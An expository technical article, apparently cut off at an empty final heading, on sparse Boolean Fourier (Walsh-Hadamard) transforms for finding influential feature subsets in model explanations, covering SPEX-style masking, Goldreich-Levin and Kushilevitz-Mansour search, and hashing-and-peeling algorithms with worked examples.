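# Sparse Boolean Fourier (Hadamard) transforms for finding influential feature subsets from few model queries

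## How Fourier coefficients measure the joint effect of features

A sparse Boolean Fourier transform is an algorithm that finds the large Fourier coefficients of a function on strings of n bits without evaluating the function on all 2^n strings. Such algorithms come from learning theory, where they are used to learn unknown functions, and coding theory, where they are used to decode corrupted messages. Machine-learning researchers now use them to explain the outputs of neural networks. The researchers remove parts of an input, record how the output changes, and work out from a limited number of trials which parts matter, alone or in combination. The underlying transform is also called the Walsh-Hadamard transform or the Hadamard transform.

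The most popular explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, use marginal attribution, which gives each part of the input one score and doesn't score combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025), which brought sparse Fourier transforms to large language models, shows the problem with a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Marginal methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the words are praise only in combination. Fourier coefficients supply a score for every subset of words, including this pair.

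### Masks and the value function

The analysis starts with one model and one input, which is divided into n features, such as the words or sentences of a text or square patches of a picture. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SPEX, also uses features that are not parts of an input, namely training examples and attention heads, which are components inside a language model.

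A mask m is a string of n bits in which 1 keeps a feature and 0 removes it. For the six words of "Her acting never fails to impress", the mask 110111 removes "never". The method of removal depends on the kind of feature. Kang and colleagues replace removed words with a neutral placeholder token and blur removed image patches. Butler and colleagues set the output of a removed attention head to zero. Removing training examples means retraining the model without them.

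The value function f(m) is a single number computed from the model's output under mask m. In sentiment analysis, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score the classifier computes before converting scores to probabilities. For a true-or-false puzzle, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". When the model writes text, a common choice is the log-probability it assigns, given the masked input, to the answer it gave for the full input. Each choice defines a different f, so an explanation of one does not explain another. An explanation also applies to only one input, because f changes with the input. One evaluation of f is called a query and usually takes one run of the model.

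### The transform and its inverse

The 2^n values of f fully describe how the model responds to masking, but a list of them is hard to interpret. The transform replaces them with 2^n coefficients, one for each subset of the features.

The building blocks are parity functions. For a subset S, the parity function χ_S(m) equals +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in S, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. For the empty set it is +1 everywhere. The Fourier coefficient of S is the average of this sign times the value function, over all masks:

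F(S) = 2^(−n) · Σ_m χ_S(m) · f(m)

The inverse transform rebuilds f from the coefficients:

f(m) = Σ_S χ_S(m) · F(S)

*A Brief Introduction to Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Cube* (de Wolf, 2008) describes F(S) as a measure of the correlation between f and the parity function of S. F(S) is large and positive if f tends to be high when the mask keeps an even number of features from S and low when it keeps an odd number. It is large and negative if this pattern is reversed, and zero if f is uncorrelated with the parity of S.

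### "Never" and "fails" by hand

In this example, only the words "never" and "fails" are added or removed, and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The sentiment scores are hypothetical round numbers: 0 with neither word, −1 with either word alone and +1 with both. The three non-trivial parity functions have the following signs.

| Words kept | f | Sign for {never} | Sign for {fails} | Sign for the pair |
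|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "never" only | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "fails" only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| both | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying f by each column of signs and averaging gives the four coefficients:

- F(empty set) = (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −0.25
- F({never}) = (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25
- F({fails}) = (0 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25
- F({never, fails}) = (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +0.75

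The pair has by far the largest coefficient. The inverse transform recovers the original scores by adding the coefficients, each multiplied by its sign. When both words are kept, the sign is −1 for each single word and +1 for the pair, so f = −0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. When neither is kept, all signs are +1, so f = −0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 0. When only "never" is kept, f = −0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.75 = −1, and keeping only "fails" gives the same score.

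The Banzhaf value of a feature is a marginal score, the average change in f from adding that feature over every way of keeping or removing the others. Adding "never" changes the score by −1 when "fails" is absent and by +2 when it is present, so its Banzhaf value is +0.5, and the same is true of "fails". Both values match the general rule Kang and colleagues derive, that the Banzhaf value of feature i equals −2F({i}). But these two values don't show that either word alone lowers the sentiment. A prediction built from them and the average score of −0.25 would be −0.75 for neither word, −0.25 for one word and +0.25 for both. The predicted score is therefore lowest when both words are removed, while the actual score is lowest when exactly one is kept.

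The minus sign in the Banzhaf rule comes from the convention that a kept feature contributes a factor of −1 to the parity, so a feature that raises the output gets a negative coefficient. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), a paper on estimating monotone functions, instead codes a 1 as +1 and a 0 as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient whose subset has an odd number of members. The SPEX paper is inconsistent about whether a 1 keeps or masks a feature, and switching between the two reverses the same signs. The absolute values are the same under all these conventions.

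### Orthogonality and Parseval's identity

The inverse works because different parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all masks. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, a feature in both subsets contributes its sign twice and the two signs cancel, so the product is the parity function of the features in exactly one subset. If S and T are the same, there are no such features and the product is 1 for every mask. If they differ, the masks can be paired so that the two masks in each pair differ only in one such feature. The product has opposite signs on these two masks, so its average over all masks is zero. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls orthogonality the fact beneath the whole subject. Orthogonality also implies that every real-valued function on n bits, including f, has exactly one expansion in parity functions.

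Squaring the expansion and averaging over all masks removes every cross term, and what is left is Parseval's identity:

average of f(m)² = Σ_S F(S)²

In the example, the left side is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The right side is three times 0.0625 plus 0.5625, which is also 0.75. The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of f, so the squares of all the other coefficients add up to the variance of f over random masks, which is 0.6875 here. The pair accounts for 82 percent of the variance (0.5625), and the two single words together account for the other 18 percent.

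This accounting makes the coefficients useful for explanation. A surrogate is a simple function that stands in for the model, such as an expansion with only a few terms. De Wolf notes that, by the same argument as Parseval's identity, a surrogate's mean squared error equals the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and the true ones. Leaving out subset S therefore adds exactly F(S)² to the error, whatever other terms the surrogate contains, and the best surrogate with s terms keeps the s coefficients largest in magnitude. Butler and colleagues measure a surrogate's faithfulness by R², which is one minus the ratio of this error to the variance of f. In the example, a surrogate made of the mean and the two single words has an R² of 0.18, while one made of the mean and the pair reaches 0.82 with one term fewer.

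Faithfulness is an average over uniformly random masks, each of which removes about half of the features. The unmasked input is only one of the 2^n masks, so a surrogate with a high R² can still be inaccurate on that input.

### Influential subsets and influential features

In what follows, an influential subset is a subset S whose coefficient F(S) is large in absolute value. In the analysis of Boolean functions, "influence" has an older, different meaning that applies to single features. The influence of feature i is the sum of F(S)² over all subsets S that contain i. It equals one quarter of the mean squared change in f when feature i flips between kept and removed. This is because, as *Influence as soft sparsity* states, flipping feature i changes f by twice the sum of the terms whose subsets contain i, apart from the sign. For "never", the changes are −1 and +2, their squares average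 2.5, and a quarter of that is 0.625. Adding the squared coefficients gives the same number, 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625.

A feature can have the maximum influence and still have a Banzhaf value of zero. Let f be the parity function of all n features. Every feature then has influence 1, as O'Donnell points out, because flipping any of them always flips the output. Yet only the coefficient for the full set is non-zero, and every Banzhaf value is zero. A high influence shows that a feature matters but not which other features it acts with, and the Banzhaf values in this example show neither.

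De Wolf also defines a third quantity, the influence of a set of variables. It is the probability that the output is still undetermined after every variable outside the set has taken a random value. If f depends only on "never", the set {never, fails} has influence 1 in this sense, because the output stays undetermined until "never" is set. But the pair's coefficient is zero, because "fails" has no effect on the output. The coefficient is more discriminating for an explanation because it does not count the effect of one member as an effect of the whole subset.

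### The same numbers in experimental statistics

Statisticians know these coefficients from factorial experiments, which give each unit some combination of several treatments to find out which treatments work together. *A Primer for the Walsh Transform* (2023) explains this correspondence as a generalization of how biologists measure interactions between genes. The bit string 10110 stands for the group that received treatments 1, 3 and 4 but not 2 and 5, and a list of 2^n results, one per group, serves as f. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) gives the corresponding matrix of signs for K two-level factors. It has one column for the overall mean, K columns for the main effects, one column for each pair of factors, and so on up to one column for the interaction of all K.

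Factorial effects differ from Fourier coefficients only in scaling. *Debiased and Simultaneous Inference for Heterogeneous Factorial Effect Modifiers* (2026) divides the signed sum of outcomes by 2^(K−1) instead of 2^K, so its effects are twice as large as the Fourier coefficients. With one factor, the result is the main effect, which for "never" is +0.5 and equals its Banzhaf value. With two factors, the result is a difference in differences. Adding "never" changes the score by +2 when "fails" is present and by −1 when it is absent. These changes differ by 3, and the factorial effect is half of that, 1.5, which is twice the Fourier coefficient of 0.75.

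For larger subsets the pattern continues. Take the alternating sum of f over all ways of keeping or removing the members of S, and average it over the settings of the other features. Kang and colleagues show that this average, the Banzhaf interaction index, equals (−2)^|S| · F(S), where |S| is the number of features in S. For the pair that is 4 × 0.75 = 3, as it should be. (The conversion table in ProxySPEX prints −2F(S) for the same index, which is right only for single features and must be a slip.)

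The full set of coefficients, called the spectrum, shows whether features interact. If f is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, then every coefficient on two or more features is zero, so a non-zero one is evidence of an interaction. However, a zero coefficient for a pair does not rule out an interaction between its two features, because the coefficient is an average over everything else in the input. For example, two words that reinforce each other in half of the contexts and cancel in the other half can have a pair coefficient of zero. Their joint effect then appears in the coefficient of a larger subset that also includes the features that distinguish those contexts.

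Herman and Doro (2026), in *Statistics of a multi-factor function from its Fourier transform*, observe that the transform used in experimental design and the Fourier transform coincide when every factor has two levels. They credit the statistician I. J. Good with summarizing the efficient methods for such designs and extending them to Fourier analysis. Good's paper was a major motivation for Cooley and Tukey's fast Fourier transform. Herman and Doro also object, correctly, that the name "Walsh-Hadamard" belongs to a matrix with its rows in a different order, though almost everyone still uses the name for this transform.

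### Sparsity and degree

The sparsity s of f is the number of coefficients that are non-zero, or large enough to matter. The degree d is the size of the largest subset with a non-negligible coefficient. The example has sparsity 4 and degree 2, the highest possible values for two features. But if a review has 300 words and the output depends on only five of them, at most 2^5 = 32 of the 2^300 coefficients are non-zero.

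Parseval's identity limits the number of large coefficients. If f stays between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can reach 0.1 in absolute value, whatever n is. Sparsity is the stronger condition that a few large coefficients account for most of the variance, and not every function satisfies it. De Wolf gives the counterexample of a function whose values are chosen at random from −1 and +1, which makes every coefficient around 1/√(2^n) in absolute value. With 20 features, such a function has about a million coefficients of roughly 0.001 each, so no short list of subsets can explain it.

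There is some reason to expect a trained model to behave better, at least in having low degree. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods* that the parity of all n bits changes sign whenever any single bit flips. They are discussing probability distributions over bit strings, but the point also applies here. For f to have a large coefficient on a large subset, it must take very different values on many pairs of masks that differ in one feature, across the whole range of masks. It would be strange for a sentiment score to jump with every deleted word, in a direction that depended on whether the number of words already deleted was odd or even. Low degree is therefore plausible for language, but only measurements on actual models can establish it.

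### The search problem

Once all 2^n values of f are known, a fast version of the transform can compute the spectrum with only about n · 2^n additions and subtractions. The hard part is getting those values, because each one requires a query to the model. In one experiment on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model of modest size, Butler and colleagues report about 1.7 seconds per query on an H100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, querying all 1,048,576 masks of a 20-feature input would take about 20 days. Their experiment had 96 features, for which the full set of masks would take about 4 × 10^21 years. They ran 5,000 masks in about two and a half hours.

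A few thousand queries are plenty for estimating any one coefficient. F(S) is an average over masks, so we can approximate it with a random sample of masks. If f lies between −1 and 1, then 10,000 random masks give a standard error of at most 0.01, and we can reuse the same sample for any other subset. But we have to choose S first. Trying every subset means computing 2^n averages, and even if we only try subsets of at most d features, the number grows roughly as n^d. Perhaps a few dozen of the 2^n coefficients are large, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and every query used to look for them requires a run of the model.

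## Adaptive search for large coefficients: Goldreich-Levin and Kushilevitz-Mansour

An algorithm can measure the combined size of billions of Fourier coefficients without knowing any one of them. It can therefore divide the 2^n subsets into groups, discard every group whose total is too small, and keep dividing the rest until each group holds a single subset. Goldreich and Levin found this method while working on cryptography (*A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, 1989). Kushilevitz and Mansour made it a general procedure for finding large coefficients (*Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum*, 1993, first presented in 1991).

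### The cryptographic origin

A one-way function makes it easy to compute an output y from a secret string x, but infeasible to recover x from y. Even so, y might reveal some facts about x. Goldreich and Levin wanted a single bit of information about x that nobody can predict from y much better than by tossing a coin. They proved that the parity of a random subset of x's bits has this property, even when the subset is public.

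The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program is given y and the selection, and guesses the parity correctly 55 percent of the time. For a fixed secret x, the guess is a function of the selection that agrees on 55 percent of inputs with the parity function of S, where S is the set of positions at which x has a 1. The survey *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* converts agreement on a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs to a Fourier coefficient of 2ε, which is 0.1 here. An attacker who can list all subsets with coefficients of at least 0.1 therefore gets a short list that includes x. The attacker then applies the one-way function to each candidate to see which one gives y. This inverts the function, contradicting the assumption that it is hard to invert.

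If the program is right more than three quarters of the time, S is easy to find with a method described in *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (Galbraith, Laity and Shani, 2016). The attacker runs the program on a random selection, then again with bit i of the selection flipped. The true parity changes only if i belongs to S. The two answers are both correct more than half the time, so a majority vote over many random selections determines whether i is in S. With a less accurate program, several parity functions may fit its answers equally well, and the search has to follow several candidates at once. According to Galbraith and colleagues, Kushilevitz and Mansour were the first to treat functions with more than one large coefficient explicitly, and also extended the method to real-valued functions. The value function of a masked model is of this kind.

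### The search tree

Put the n features in any fixed order. A branch at level j consists of every subset S whose members among the first j features are exactly a given set A. Each of the remaining n − j features may be in S or not, so the branch holds 2^(n−j) subsets. Its weight is the sum of F(S)² over those subsets. The search for coefficients of absolute value θ or more then runs as follows.

1. Start at level 0 with one branch that holds all 2^n subsets.
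2. Split each surviving branch in two, according to whether the next feature is in the subset.
3. Estimate the weight of each new branch and drop those that are too light to contain a coefficient of size θ.
4. Repeat until every feature is decided and each surviving branch holds one subset.

The film-review example has coefficients of −0.25 for the empty set, {never} and {fails}, and +0.75 for {never, fails}. With θ = 0.5, the search keeps a branch only if its weight is at least θ² = 0.25. It first splits on "never". The branch without "never" has weight 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, so the search drops it. The other branch contains every subset with "never", so its weight, 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625, equals that word's influence. The search keeps this branch and splits it on "fails". It then drops {never}, which has weight 0.0625, and keeps {never, fails}, which has weight 0.5625.

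### Estimating a branch's weight from pairs of queries

The method would be useless if weighing a branch meant computing each of its coefficients. But a branch's weight is also an average over pairs of masks. Write a mask as (y, x), where y is its first j bits and x is the rest. Hold x fixed, multiply f(y, x) by the parity χ_A(y), and average over all y. In the Fourier expansion of f, orthogonality cancels every term whose choice among the first j features differs from A. The result is a function of x alone:

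g(x) = Σ_T F(A ∪ T) · χ_T(x)

Here T runs over all subsets of the undecided features, so the coefficients of g are exactly the coefficients in the branch. By Parseval's identity, their squares add up to the average of g(x)². Since g(x) is itself an average over y, its square is the product of two such averages, which can use two independent random strings y and y′:

weight = average of f(y, x) · f(y′, x) · χ_A(y) · χ_A(y′)

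The experimenter draws a random mask, makes a second one by redrawing its first j bits, and runs the model on both. The experimenter then multiplies the two outputs and flips the sign of the product if one mask keeps an even number of features from A and the other an odd number. The average of many such products estimates the branch's weight. The first j bits of the two masks, y and y′, have to be independent. If they were always the same, the parities would cancel, and every branch would appear to have a weight equal to the average of f².

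The formula gives the right answer for the branch with "never". When "fails" is absent, g = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and when it is present, g = (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. The average of the squares is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, as before.

The algorithm has to choose its own queries because random sampling almost never produces the pairs of masks it needs. At level 1, the two masks in a pair must agree on every feature except possibly the first, and two random masks of 96 features do so with probability 2^(−95). Kocaoglu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching*, described learning sparse functions efficiently from random examples alone as an outstanding open problem. Compressed sensing methods, which recover a sparse vector from a few linear measurements, can work with few random examples, but their running time is exponential in n because they keep one column for every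 subset of features. When explaining a model, the experimenter decides which masks to run, so the need for chosen queries is no obstacle.

### Why few branches survive

Each subset belongs to exactly one branch at each level, so the weights at any level add up to the average of f². If f lies between −1 and 1, that total is at most 1, so at most 1/w branches at that level can have weight w or more.

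The cutoff has to allow for error in the estimates. In *Lecture 18*, a set of MIT course notes, Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) estimate each weight to within θ²/4 and drop a branch if the estimate is below 3θ²/4. A branch with a coefficient of size θ weighs at least θ², so its estimate is at least 3θ²/4 and the branch is kept. Every branch that survives weighs at least θ²/2, so at most 2/θ² survive at each level. For θ = 0.1, that is 200 branches, however many features there are. With 96 features, the search makes at most 200 × 2 × 96 = 38,400 tests, while there are about 8 × 10^28 subsets.

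Finally, Rubinfeld and Peng estimate the coefficient of each remaining subset separately and discard the small ones. With high probability, the final list contains every subset with |F(S)| ≥ θ and none with |F(S)| < θ/2. Subsets in between may appear. The number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/θ.

A heavy branch may contain no large coefficient, because many small ones can add up to the same weight. Such branches slow the search but do not produce false results. For example, if the values of f are random choices of −1 and +1, the weight spreads evenly, and each of the 128 branches at level 7 weighs about 0.0078. With θ = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.0075, so many of these branches may survive. At level 8 the branches weigh half as much, so the search drops them all and returns an empty list. The guarantee thus holds for every f, sparse or not, though an empty list does not help explain a model.

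The guarantee also doesn't depend on the size of the subsets. A parity of 40 features is no harder to find than a pair with the same coefficient. O'Donnell contrasts this with the simpler approach of estimating every coefficient up to some degree, which needs only random examples but misses any larger subset.

### Why small decision trees have concentrated spectra

Kushilevitz and Mansour used the search to learn decision trees. A decision tree computes f(m) by checking one bit of the mask at a time. Each bit's value determines which bit to check next, until the tree reaches a leaf that holds the output value. Suppose the tree has L leaves, with values between −1 and 1.

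Each leaf contributes its value on the masks that reach it and zero on all others. A mask reaches a leaf at depth k if k particular bits have the right values, so the leaf's indicator (1 if the mask reaches it, 0 if not) is a product of k factors. Each factor is (1 + χ_i)/2 if the path requires feature i to be removed and (1 − χ_i)/2 if it requires the feature to be kept. Multiplying these out gives 2^k terms, one for each subset of the features on the path, each with coefficient ±2^(−k). The absolute values of one leaf's coefficients therefore add up to 1, and those of the whole tree to at most L. No subset is larger than the depth of the tree, because its features must all lie on one path.

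*Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*, a teaching handout, shows that this bound on the sum forces the spectrum to concentrate. At most L²/ε coefficients can have magnitude ε/L or more, since otherwise their magnitudes would add up to more than L. The squares of the smaller coefficients add up to at most (ε/L) · L = ε. A search with θ = ε/L therefore finds enough coefficients to predict f with a mean squared error of about ε.

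A tree with few leaves can still be deep, for instance if it checks 50 features in a row and can stop after each one. But a random mask reaches a leaf at depth k with probability only 2^(−k), so O'Donnell can cut off every path after log₂(L/ε) checks and change the output on at most a fraction ε of masks. Nearly all the weight therefore lies on subsets of at most log₂(L/ε) features.

These arguments apply to any model whose response to masking resembles a small tree, whatever its internal structure. They are also why ProxySPEX can fit trees to a model's outputs and read the coefficients directly from the trees.

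### A trial on neural networks

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) adapts the search to the inside of neural networks. The features are the neurons of one layer, each coded as on or off, and f is an output score of the network. The paper applies the method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned to recognize emotions in text.

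Most on-off patterns never occur when a network processes real data, and Reing and colleagues argue that its output on such patterns reveals little about its normal operation. They therefore set f to zero on every pattern outside the data. As a result, several subsets can have the same coefficient. In their example with five neurons, only four of the 32 possible patterns are observed, and on those four the output always matches neuron 3. Eight subsets, including the set of all five neurons, have a coefficient of 1/8, rather than one subset having a large coefficient. This happens because neuron 4 always agrees with neuron 3, neuron 5 never changes, and neurons 1 and 2 together determine neuron 3. Their modified search rejects a neuron if its values can be predicted from those of the neurons already in the subset.

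The filter gives shorter explanations, but it can't show whether the network uses neuron 3 or neuron 4. Only patterns where the two neurons differ could show this, and f is zero on all such patterns by construction. Restricting f to the data also makes the branch test harder to run, because the test needs pairs of patterns that agree on every undecided neuron, and a dataset may contain few such pairs.

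### The cost when each query is a model run

For θ = 0.1, each branch test needs an error of at most θ²/4 = 0.0025. Because the products in the average lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most λ with probability at least 1 − δ after 2·ln(2/δ)/λ² samples. With λ = 0.0025 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.7 million pairs, or 3.4 million queries. At the 1.7 seconds per query that Butler and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one branch test would take more than two months.

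The test needs many pairs mainly because it must detect a weight of 0.01 in an average of products that can each be as large as 1. Hoeffding's inequality is a worst-case bound, but if f takes only the values −1 and +1, a normal approximation still gives about 1.1 million pairs. The number of pairs grows as 1/θ⁴, so halving θ multiplies it by 16. For a tree with 16 leaves and ε = 0.1, the general argument above sets θ to 0.00625, and a single test would need about 110 billion pairs.

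The full search has up to 38,400 tests for 96 features. To keep the overall failure probability at 0.01, each test can fail only about once in four million runs, which raises the number of pairs it needs to about 5.1 million. With new pairs for every test, the search would take roughly 21,000 years.

However, the tests can share their queries, because the masks in a test depend on the level j but not on the set A, which only determines the signs of the products. One batch of pairs per level is therefore enough for all the branches at that level. This reduces the total to about a billion queries, or about 50 years of running time. Doubling the number of features would roughly double this total but square the number of possible masks. The algorithm is efficient in the theorists' sense, but they treat a query as a call to a fast subroutine, and model queries are much slower.

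The search also takes n successive rounds, because the branches to test at each level depend on which ones were kept at the previous level. In Rubinfeld and Peng's version, each test draws its own samples, so the model runs must also wait for earlier results. Goldreich and Levin avoid this by making all their queries in an initial stage and reusing them for every candidate, which leaves n rounds of arithmetic but only one round of queries. Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, calls queries non-adaptive if they do not depend on the function being learned. Such queries can run in parallel on as many processors as are available.

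Later algorithms need far fewer queries. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) credits Bshouty and colleagues with a method whose query count grows as (n/θ²) · log(n/(δθ)). Ignoring an unspecified constant factor, that is about 110,000 queries for 96 features, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, or about two days at 1.7 seconds per query. For real-valued functions between −1 and 1, *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states a bound that grows as n · log n times a polynomial in 1/θ and log(1/δ).

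For decision trees of depth d, the query count can avoid the factor n. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes a non-adaptive algorithm whose query count grows as 2^(2d) · d² · log² n. The algorithm evaluates f on small random families of masks. Each family has so few free bits that an ordinary transform can compute all the coefficients of the restricted function. This approach is closely related to hashing.

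## Hashing coefficients into bins and peeling them out

An experimenter who varies only ten features and fixes the others needs to run only 1,024 masks, and an ordinary Walsh-Hadamard transform of the outputs takes very little compute. Each number in the result is a sum of many coefficients of f. But if only a few coefficients are non-zero, most of these sums contain one non-zero coefficient or none, and a second experiment that varies ten other features groups the coefficients differently. Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli (2013) built the SparseFHT algorithm on this observation in *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity*. Its queries are all non-adaptive, and it recovers the non-zero coefficients exactly, provided that all the others are exactly zero and the outputs contain no noise. Li, Bradley and colleagues (2015) refined the analysis and extended the method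 to noisy outputs in *SPRIGHT*.

### Why a small transform adds coefficients together

Suppose there are four features, and every mask removes features 1 and 2 while features 3 and 4 vary. A removed feature never changes a parity, so on these four masks the parity of a subset depends only on which of features 3 and 4 it contains. The subsets {3}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} therefore have the same parity function here, and the four queries cannot separate their coefficients. A transform of the four outputs gives one number for all four subsets, the sum of their coefficients. In signal processing, this effect is called aliasing.

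The general version uses a binary matrix M with n rows and b columns, where each column is a mask. The experimenter runs the 2^b masks Mℓ, where ℓ is any string of b bits and the arithmetic is modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Output j of the small transform is

U(j) = 2^(−b) · Σ_ℓ (−1)^⟨j,ℓ⟩ · f(Mℓ)

where ⟨j,ℓ⟩ is the number of positions at which both strings have a 1. Now write each subset S as a string k of n bits, with a 1 for each member, and replace f by its Fourier expansion. The sign of S on the mask Mℓ is (−1)^⟨k,Mℓ⟩, which equals (−1)^⟨Mᵀk,ℓ⟩. By orthogonality on b bits, the sum over ℓ cancels every subset except those with Mᵀk = j, which leaves

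U(j) = Σ F(k), over all k with Mᵀk = j

The b-bit string Mᵀk is the hash of the subset, and U(j) is bin j. Bit i of the hash is 1 if the subset shares an odd number of features with column i of M. If M selects b features to vary, the hash consists of the bits of k at those positions.

In that case a bin holds the same subsets as a branch of the Goldreich-Levin search tree. Hashing gives the exact sum of their coefficients, whereas the Goldreich-Levin search estimates the sum of their squares, and 2^b queries are enough for all 2^b bins. But coefficients of opposite sign can cancel when summed, which cannot happen with squares.

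### How shifts flip signs

A shift p is a fixed string of n bits that the experimenter adds to every mask in the group, modulo 2. This flips the mask at every position where p has a 1. The parity of S on the mask m + p is the product of its parities on m and on p, so each coefficient enters its bin with a known sign:

U_p(j) = Σ (−1)^⟨p,k⟩ · F(k), over all k with Mᵀk = j

When M selects features and p has a single 1, at a feature that every mask in the group removes, shifting by p means running the same masks again with that feature kept. Every coefficient whose subset contains the feature changes sign, and the rest stay the same. A shift at one of the b varying features only reorders the same masks, so it provides no new information. Scheibler and colleagues therefore use n − b shifts, one for each fixed feature.

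### Reading a subset from the signs

Each bin now has one unshifted value and n − b shifted ones. If all of them are zero, the bin is empty. If the bin is a singleton, with exactly one non-zero coefficient, the ratio of each shifted value to the unshifted one is +1 or −1. The ratio is −1 when the subset contains the corresponding feature and +1 otherwise. These signs give n − b bits of k, the bin's label gives the other b, and the unshifted value is the coefficient. If any ratio differs from ±1, at least two coefficients have collided in the bin.

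An example from Li and colleagues has four features and four non-zero coefficients: 2 at 0100, 4 at 0110, 1 at 1010 and 1 at 1111. The string 0110 stands for the subset {2,3}. The first group of masks varies features 3 and 4. Its unshifted masks 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011 give the outputs 8, 6, −4 and −2, whose signed averages are 2, 0, 5 and 1. The second group varies features 1 and 2. Each group also uses two shifts, each of which keeps one of the group's two fixed features.

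| Group | Bin | Unshifted | First shift | Second shift | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two bits (shifts keep feature 1, then 2) | 00 | 2 | 2 | −2 | singleton 0100 |
| | 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| | 10 | 5 | 3 | −3 | collision |
| | 11 | 1 | −1 | −1 | singleton 1111 |
| First two bits (shifts keep feature 3, then 4) | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |
| | 01 | 6 | −2 | 6 | collision |
| | 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | singleton 1010 |
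| | 11 | 1 | −1 | −1 | singleton 1111 |

(Li and colleagues swap the labels of the first two bins when they explain the singleton test, and print a wrong sign for 0110. The values in the table follow from the definitions.)

In the first row, the ratios are +1 and −1, so the subset lacks feature 1 and contains feature 2. The label 00 rules out features 3 and 4, so the subset is 0100, with the value 2. One shift is not enough to detect every collision. In the bin with the value 6, the second ratio is +1, as in a singleton, because neither of the bin's two subsets contains feature 4. Only the first ratio, −1/3, reveals the collision.

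The test can also fail when all n − b shifts are used. Suppose f is −1 when features 1 and 2 are both kept and +1 otherwise. Its coefficients are +1/2 for the empty set, +1/2 for each single feature and −1/2 for the pair. If both features are fixed, all four coefficients fall into one bin. The bin's value is 1 with no shift, with feature 1 kept and with feature 2 kept, as if it held a single coefficient of 1 for the empty set. Each shift adds only one feature, so none of them tests the case where both are kept, which is the only case where f is −1.

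Scheibler and colleagues exclude such coincidences by assuming that the non-zero coefficients come from a continuous distribution, which gives an exact coincidence probability zero. They call this assumption very mild, and it probably is for measured signals. But logical functions such as AND have coefficients of equal size, and an interaction between two words can easily resemble an AND. Random shifts, which the noise-tolerant versions use, are safer because about a quarter of them keep both features.

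### Peeling the example

The table already gives three of the four coefficients: 0100, 1010 and 1111. The fourth, 0110, collides in both groups. Peeling recovers it by removing the known coefficients from the bins that contain them.

The coefficient at 0100 also belongs to bin 01 of the second group. Its value is 2 under both of that group's shifts, since it contains neither feature 3 nor feature 4. Subtracting it turns the bin's values from 6, −2, 6 into 4, −4, 4. The ratios are now −1 and +1, so the remaining subset contains feature 3 but not feature 4. Together with the label 01, this gives 0110 with the value 4.

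In the other collision, subtracting the coefficient at 1010, with its signs, from 5, 3, −3 leaves 4, 4, −4, which is again a singleton at 0110 with the value 4. Once the algorithm has subtracted each of the four coefficients from every bin that contains it, all the bins are zero and the algorithm stops.

The example shows the mechanism but saves no queries. It uses two groups of four masks, each with three versions, for a total of 24 queries, although four features have only 16 possible masks. Running each repeated mask only once still takes 15 queries, one for every mask except the full input.

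### The link to erasure-correcting codes

Peeling comes from coding theory. When a network loses packets, the receiver usually knows which ones are missing. A sender can guard against losses by choosing the packets so that certain groups add up to zero. The receiver subtracts the received packets from each group's sum, which recovers the missing packet in any group that lacks only one. It then subtracts the recovered packet from the sums of the other groups that contain it, which may leave another group with only one unknown. *Learning to Understand* (2024), which applies peeling to a different transform, credits fountain codes, a family of codes for lossy channels, with popularizing the technique.

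*A FFAST framework for computing a k-sparse DFT* (Pawar and Ramchandran, 2013) applied the idea to the ordinary Fourier transform, and SparseFHT follows its design. In the paper's comparison, the non-zero coefficients correspond to lost packets, the zero coefficients to packets that arrived, and the bins to the sums. Coding theorists draw this as a bipartite graph, with the non-zero coefficients on one side, the bins on the other, and a line from each coefficient to the bin that contains it in each group. A singleton is a bin with one line. Peeling deletes the coefficient connected to a singleton, along with all of that coefficient's lines, and succeeds if no lines are left.

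The receiver knows which packets are missing, but nobody knows in advance which coefficients are non-zero. For the ordinary Fourier transform, this only doubles the number of samples, because one shift is enough to locate a singleton. The shift multiplies each coefficient by a complex number whose angle encodes the coefficient's exact position. In the Hadamard transform, a shift can only change a coefficient's sign, which gives one bit. Finding a subset among the 2^(n−b) that share a bin therefore takes n − b shifts, which adds the logarithmic factor to the query count.

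### The theorem and its assumption

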